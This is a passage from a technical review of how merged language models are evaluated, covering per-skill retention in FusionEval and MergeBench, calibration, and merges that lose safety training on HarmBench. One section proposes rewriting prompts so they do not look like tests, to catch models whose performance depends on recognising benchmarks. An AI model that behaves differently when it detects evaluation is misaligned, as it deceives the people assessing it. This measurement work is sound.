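Sumita and colleagues merged models by stacking layers rather than averaging weights. They put the lower layers of an aligned model, one trained to follow human preferences, under the upper layers of its base model. They tried every possible split for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on translation, summarisation, stories and dialogue, with 500 prompts for each task. As more layers came from the aligned model, variety of meaning generally fell from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. In many tasks, however, some merges had more varied wording than either original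 model.

A consistency test that compares wording, such as exact match, would penalise merges that give the same answer in different words. Sorting responses by behaviour avoids this, and separately measuring how much the responses vary in meaning shows whether the model has started to repeat itself. Response quality should be reported alongside these results, because incoherent responses are also varied.

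The study compared merging models with changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. The merges usually offered better combinations of diversity and quality, though for Qwen they only matched the base model on variety of meaning. The study scored each method by the area its results covered on a graph of diversity against quality. This measure somewhat favours the merges, because an extra result can never reduce the area, and the study tested 31 Llama merges and 27 Qwen merges but only 11 temperatures for each model.

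Prompt format can also determine which model gets the higher quality scores. Every Qwen merge beat the aligned model on translation and summarisation, but so did the base model. Sumita and colleagues attribute this to their plain-text prompts, which lacked the chat template that the aligned model expects. With the template, the aligned model might have scored highest. They also warn that such merges may not keep all of the aligned model's safety behaviour.

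### Chat, tool use and prompts that do not look like tests

*BACAM* (2026) merges agents, which are models that act through tools, for multi-turn interactions. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) scores merged models on coding, tool use and questions about documents of up to 896,000 tokens. These scores measure how well a merged model performs in each setting, but not whether it handles the same request the same way in a chat and in a tool-use task. A limited search found no tests of merged models that make this comparison or use prompts designed not to look like tests.

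The warfarin item shows how the first kind of test could work. The developer puts the question to the merged model in a chat, then gives it an ordering tool and the customer's record, and grades what it does. A model that warns the user in the chat but places the order as an agent is inconsistent. Merges of a chat parent and a tool-use parent are especially important to test, because each parent may have learned the right behaviour in only one setting. The developer also needs to count failed tool calls separately, because a merged model that can no longer use the tool would place no order and appear cautious.

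For the second kind, the developer could rewrite exam-like items as ordinary requests, removing the answer options and tidy formatting and adding the typos and irrelevant details found in real messages. The graders would check these variants like any others. If the merged model behaves acceptably more often than its parents on the exam-like items but not on the rewritten ones, its lead may depend on the prompts looking like a benchmark.

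## Losses in single skills and in safety that an average score hides

A merged model can behave consistently and score well on average even if it has lost almost everything that one of its parents learned. An average over many benchmarks may hardly change when one skill is lost, though people who need that skill will notice. To find such losses, a developer has to score each skill separately.

### Average and minimum retention

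Let $s_b(\theta)$ be the merged model's score on benchmark $b$, and $s_b^{\text{parent}}$ the score of the parent trained for that skill. Over $K$ benchmarks,

$$\text{average retention} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{s_b(\theta)}{s_b^{\text{parent}}}, \qquad \text{minimum retention} = \min_{b}\frac{s_b(\theta)}{s_b^{\text{parent}}}$$

A merged model that reaches 105% of the parent's score on seven benchmarks and 40% on the eighth has an average retention of 97% and a minimum of 40%.

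The minimum is itself biased downward, because the lowest of several noisy ratios is usually low partly by chance. If a merge fully preserves performance on eight benchmarks, and each ratio has an independent standard error of 0.05, the lowest ratio will still average about 0.93. A minimum slightly below 1 is therefore no evidence of a loss, particularly if it comes from a small benchmark.

### FusionEval

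Earlier merging benchmarks rarely covered tool use or parent models trained on long written reasoning. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *FUSIONEVAL*. They fine-tuned five parents from each of three base models: Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each parent was trained on one skill (mathematics, code, science, following instructions or calling tools) with between 180,000 and 334,000 examples.

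The eight benchmarks include two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and two versions of the programming test LiveCodeBench. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. IFEval and IFBench check whether a response obeys explicit constraints, and BFCL v3 has 4,441 tasks that involve calling tools. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on five of the benchmarks, and its last two columns cover all eight.

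| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tool use | Average retention | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent for that skill | 67.9 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average | 39.8 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 34.1 | 0.778 | 0.505 |
| Task arithmetic | 68.1 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 74.5 | 31.5 | 0.961 | 0.466 |
| TIES | 63.5 | 44.5 | 52.3 | 73.7 | 34.8 | 0.940 | 0.515 |
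| DELLA | 69.4 | 51.3 | 58.2 | 71.9 | 37.8 | 0.990 | 0.561 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 72.1 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 75.1 | 39.1 | 0.977 | 0.580 |
| One model, pooled data | 51.5 | 36.2 | 31.2 | 67.4 | 63.1 | 0.773 | 0.590 |
| MOPD | 59.8 | 42.6 | 45.5 | 80.3 | 66.9 | 0.955 | 0.859 |

DELLA randomly deletes changes from each task vector, with a probability that depends on each change's size, and averages the remaining changes whose signs agree. Localize-and-Stitch keeps only the largest 40% of each parent's changes. MOPD further trains the pooled-data model by on-policy distillation, with all five parents as teachers, rather than merging them.

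Task arithmetic kept 96% of the parents' performance on average but less than half on tool use. Without the tool benchmark, its average would be 103%, and it would seem to outperform its parents. The average also gives more weight to mathematics, code and instruction following, which have two benchmarks each, than to science and tool use, which have one each. Giving the five skills equal weight lowers task arithmetic's average from 96% to 92%.

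The pooled-data model, trained on 70% of each parent's examples, lost different skills. It kept most of the tool-use ability but scored 31.2 on science, compared with 52.9 for the science parent. MOPD had the most even results, but on the 4B model it took about ten hours on 16 GPUs, while task arithmetic took 37 seconds.

DELLA beat the specialised parents on all five reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3 8B but on none with Llama 3.2 3B, where its average retention was 0.568 and its minimum 0.114. None of the six methods tested on Llama matched the relevant parent on any of the eight benchmarks. The Llama model is smaller as well as from a different family, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

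Cai and colleagues chose each method's settings on five of the eight benchmarks, using as few as 20 questions from some of them. The final evaluation included those questions again, so it is not an independent test, as they acknowledge. But choosing the settings this way doesn't seem to explain the high averages. For task arithmetic on Qwen3 8B, average retention was 1.07 on the three benchmarks not used to choose the settings and 1.00 on four of the five that were used, leaving out tool use. The tool-use loss is much too large to be noise, given the size of that benchmark.

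The researchers also added the parents to a merge one at a time, with tool use last. In one method, each step averaged the current merge equally with the next parent, so the tool-use parent received half of the total weight. On Qwen3 4B, this last step raised the tool score only from 29.8 to 30.0, while average retention fell from 0.744 to 0.583. The merge lost skills from the other parents and gained almost no tool-use skill, so raising a parent's coefficient may not be enough to preserve its skill.

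### Subtracting the floor

Even the low ratios for tool use make the merges look better than they are. On Qwen3 4B, the four parents with no tool training scored between 29.7 and 29.8 on the tool benchmark, and the tool-use parent scored 66.0. Task arithmetic scored 31.1, which gives a retention of 0.47 although the merge had learned almost nothing from the tool-use parent. Subtracting the score that other parents reach without the training shows this:

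$$\text{share of advantage kept} = \frac{s_{\text{merge}} - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{parent}} - s_{\text{floor}}} = \frac{31.1 - 29.8}{66.0 - 29.8} \approx 4\%$$

The next table repeats the calculation for other results in FusionEval, using the best of the other four parents as the floor.

| Model, skill and method | Specialised parent | Floor | Result | Retention | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
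| Qwen3 4B, tools, task arithmetic | 66.0 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B, tools, Fisher merging | 66.0 | 29.8 | 45.1 | 0.68 | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B, tools, Localize-and-Stitch | 67.5 | 29.8 | 39.1 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tools, DELLA | 62.6 | 21.0 | 7.1 | 0.11 | −33% |
| Qwen3 4B, science, MOPD | 51.9 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 0.71 | −25% |

A negative share means that some other parent scored higher than the combined model. With Llama, the mathematics parent scored 21.0 on tool use, more than any of the six merges. On Qwen3 4B, MOPD had the highest minimum retention of any method, 0.708, but the last row shows that it kept none of the science parent's advantage over the mathematics parent. The 0.708 came from the science benchmark, where MOPD scored below the mathematics parent.

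The share becomes unstable when the specialised parent scores barely above the floor, since a difference of a point or two then changes it a lot. Publishing the floor alongside the scores avoids this problem and lets readers do the subtraction themselves. The base model's score is another natural floor, as is the score from guessing on multiple-choice tests.

The tool scores of the four untrained Qwen3 4B parents are suspiciously similar, probably because some tasks on the benchmark reward a model for making no call, so a model that never produces a valid call still gets them right. Some of the failures that Cai and colleagues examined fit this explanation. Asked for the highest common factor of 36 and 24, one Fisher merge named the right function with the right arguments, and even worked out the answer, but put the call in the wrong kind of wrapper, so the scoring program treated it as ordinary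 text. That merge scored 29.9 on the full benchmark. Part of the loss may be in formatting calls rather than choosing tools, and a developer could perhaps restore that part easily. Telling the two kinds of failure apart requires reading the failed responses.

### MergeBench

FusionEval takes its average from *MergeBench*, in which He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared eight merging methods on five skills: instruction following, mathematics, understanding several languages, coding and safety. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and fine-tuned five parents from every one. Unlike Cai and colleagues, they chose the merging settings using stand-in tasks rather than the test scores.

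Localize-and-Stitch had the highest average retention over all eight models, 89.7%, and Fisher merging had the lowest, 83.0%. He and colleagues conclude that merging works better on stronger base models. They report that the best methods kept about 80% of the parents' performance on small pretrained models, and they claim that merges consistently kept more than 90% on the larger ones. But their figures for Llama 3.1 8B range from 78.7% to 91.7%, and only the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch passed 90%.

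Instruction tuning made a larger difference. A plain average kept 57% of its parents' performance on the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and 94% on the instruction-tuned version. The researchers suggest that parents with a longer shared training history have more compatible weights. Higher starting scores could produce the same result, because an instruction-tuned model can already follow instructions, write code and refuse many harmful requests before any specialist training. A merge could then lose everything its parents learned from specialist training and still show high retention. Calculating how much of the parents' advantage over the starting model the merge keeps would help separate the two explanations.

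The published tables average over the five skills. An average retention of 90% could mean that every skill lost 10%, or that four stayed intact and the fifth lost half. The average would not show whether that fifth skill was safety.

He and colleagues also looked for losses outside the five skills by testing general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation. On the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the task arithmetic merge kept 85% of its parents' performance on the trained skills but only 69% of the base model's performance on these other tests. TIES kept 81% on both measures. Merged models generally lost less of the base model's performance than models trained jointly on all five skills, especially when the merge used small coefficients or discarded small changes. The jointly trained models were usually better at the five skills.

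### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Chat models need skills that may conflict, such as being useful, avoiding false claims and refusing harmful requests. Yang, Jin and colleagues (*Mix Data or Merge Models?*, 2025) compared merging with training one model on mixed data for all three aims. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on ten preference datasets. For merging, they trained five parent models on different groups of these datasets. For mixing, they trained a single model on a selection from all ten, using three ways of choosing the proportions or the examples.

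Eight benchmarks measured helpfulness, including GSM8K, MMLU, two coding tests and MT-Bench. HaluEval-Wild, which tests whether a model invents facts, measured honesty. Two benchmarks measured harmlessness: Salad-Bench tests responses to harmful requests, and OR-Bench tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| | Llama 3: helpful | Honest | Harmless | Mistral: helpful | Honest | Harmless |
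|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 | 41.7 | 62.2 | 76.4 |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 73.2 | 42.5 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 42.4 | 60.6 | 77.2 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 59.6 | 59.3 | 68.2 | 42.1 | 60.2 | 77.4 |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 79.6 | 43.2 | 61.5 | 82.3 |

Model Breadcrumbs removes both the largest and the smallest changes from each task vector. RESM, the researchers' own method, adapts TSV-Merge to each layer and reduces the influence of unusual weight changes. No method scored highest on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. With Llama, the best data mixture was the most helpful, Breadcrumbs the most honest and RESM the most harmless. With Mistral, RESM was the most helpful, a combination of DELLA and TIES was the most harmless at 83.1, and the data mixture lost the least honesty. Every merge and every mixture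 was less honest than the Mistral model it started from, although the parent trained only for honesty had scored 65.2 on honesty.

Yang and colleagues summarise each method by its average relative gain over the starting model on the three aims. For Llama this is 15.0% for RESM and 10.2% for the best data mixture, and most of both figures comes from harmlessness. RESM's harmlessness score rose by 35% because its OR-Bench score went from 27.0 to 69.3, while its Salad-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. The merged model became much more willing to answer harmless requests and slightly worse at handling harmful ones. This is probably a good trade for many uses, but most readers would take a 35% gain in harmlessness to mean something else.

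If Salad-Bench alone measured harmlessness, the average gains would be about 2.9% for RESM and 2.5% for the mixture. The mixture's published harmlessness score is 73.2, but its two benchmark scores average 71.1. The study is reasonable evidence that merging can compete with mixing data, but its ranking of the two depends heavily on one test of unnecessary refusals.

### Losing safety training

A merge often combines a chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests with a specialist that has not. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with mathematics and coding specialists, then tested how often the merged models refused the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model fulfils, so lower is better. Each cell gives the rate on HarmBench, then on SORRY-Bench.

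| Attack success rate, % | Llama 3 8B: chat with mathematics | Llama 3 8B: chat with code | Mistral 7B: chat with mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 21.5 / 18.7 | 21.5 / 18.7 | 54.8 / 53.1 |
| Specialist parent | 42.0 / 50.6 | 61.3 / 90.4 | 46.0 / 69.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 / 28.9 | 38.0 / 31.1 | 55.8 / 69.6 |
| TIES | 35.8 / 37.1 | 45.0 / 46.4 | 62.0 / 79.8 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 33.0 / 35.8 | 39.5 / 36.9 | 63.8 / 70.9 |
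| Model Stock | 36.0 / 39.6 | 17.3 / 12.7 | Broken |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 / 11.3 | 14.8 / 10.2 | 16.0 / 24.2 |

Most ordinary Llama merges fulfilled more harmful requests than their chat parent but fewer than their specialist parent. Model Stock with the coding specialist was an exception and fulfilled fewer than the chat model. The Mistral results are more worrying. TIES and Breadcrumbs produced models less safe than both parents on both benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a merge will be at least as safe as its less safe parent.

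The researchers designed LED-Merging to prevent this. It estimates how strongly each weight affects the loss on safety examples or on examples of a specialist skill, and keeps a parent's change only where the weight matters in both the base model and that parent. It then discards changes to any weight selected for more than one parent. On Mistral, leaving out this last step raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 16% to 63%.

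Making the merged model safer also made it much worse at mathematics. According to its abstract, LED-Merging preserves 95% of utility, with a score of 52.4% on GSM8K for a merge of Llama's chat, mathematics and coding parents. The main text gives the same score as 66.3% of the mathematics parent's. The chat parent scored 81.1%, higher than the mathematics parent, so the merge was far worse at this test than either. It did gain coding ability that the chat parent lacked.

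For Mistral, LED-Merging scored 50.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.2% for the chat parent and 75.4% for the mathematics parent. The merge kept two thirds of the mathematics parent's score but, with the chat parent's score as the floor, less than 1% of its advantage. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it kept about a quarter of the advantage. Without the step that discards shared positions, the merge scored 72.9% on GSM8K, so the full method did not avoid the trade-off between safety and mathematics.

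### Broken responses that score well

A model can also appear safe because it no longer works. Ma and colleagues found that some Model Stock merges responded to harmful requests by repeating the standard safety instructions and then claiming not to understand the question. Such responses count as failed attacks, which would have given these models a very low and misleading attack success rate, so the researchers replaced their safety scores with an asterisk. Developers can catch this problem by also running harmless requests and checking that the model still gives useful answers.

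Answer-matching tests can also miss faults. One GSM8K problem asks how many weeks John needs to save $80 if he earns $2 an hour and works 20 hours a week. A broken merge gave the correct answer, two weeks, and then repeated it many times. A program that extracts the final answer would mark this response as correct, although no user would accept it. Ma and colleagues withheld the mathematics scores of two Breadcrumbs merges that had this fault.

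Simple counts can detect most such failures automatically. A developer can record the share of responses that reach the length limit and the share of each response made up of repeated phrases, for the merge and its parents. The developer still needs to read a sample of responses, since a merge may fail in ways these counts miss.

### Accuracy and calibration together

Even an accurate, well-formed response can mislead if the model is too sure of it. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ answers into $J$ groups by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

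$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_j - \text{confidence}_j\big|$$

where $n_j$ is the number of answers in group $j$. A model that is 90% confident of every answer and gets 40% right has an error of 0.5. A low error does not make a model good, because one that gives 40% confidence to every answer and gets 40% right scores a perfect zero, without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. Accuracy and calibration therefore belong side by side.

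Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured both on the path between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, before and after instruction tuning.

| | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
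| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Instruction tuning changed accuracy by a few points at most but made all of these models severely overconfident. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Accuracy alone would not have shown this overconfidence.

Hu and colleagues then merged each pair of models with SLERP, where $\lambda = 0$ gives the pretrained model and $\lambda = 1$ the instruction-tuned one. Some merges were more accurate than both parents and recovered much of the lost calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, $\lambda = 0.7$ gave 33.0% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for the pretrained parent and 29.1% for the instruction-tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 after instruction tuning. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks,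 $\lambda = 0.9$ gave 51.0% accuracy, only 0.3 points above the better parent, but reduced the calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074.

These best points were chosen using each benchmark's own test results, so their accuracy is subject to selection bias. The leads over the better parent are small enough for this to matter. Even on the largest version of GPQA, which has 546 questions, 1.5 points is about eight answers. The improvements in calibration are much larger and unlikely to be due to selection. The researchers also report that a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 works well across benchmarks, which is fairer evidence because it requires no search.

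The size of the accuracy gain also depends on which model the merge is compared with. For the two largest Gemma models, the best merge beat the instruction-tuned parent by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. The pretrained parent also beat the instruction-tuned parent, by 2.6 and 1.6 points, so part of the gain is recovered accuracy that was lost in instruction tuning.

A developer who only wants better calibration can use temperature scaling, which is simpler than merging. It adjusts a finished model's confidence without changing which answer the model ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. The instruction-tuned parent with temperature scaling is therefore the natural baseline for the merge.

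Moving towards the pretrained model also loses some of the benefits of instruction tuning. In the Gemma experiments, calibration on MMLU-Pro improved as $\lambda$ fell, but the models became worse at following instructions on IFEval. The merge that is best for knowledge questions may therefore be a worse assistant. Hu and colleagues also found that toxicity rose as merges moved closer to the pretrained model, although no merge was less safe than that model. They advise developers to run full safety tests on any merge selected for accuracy and calibration.
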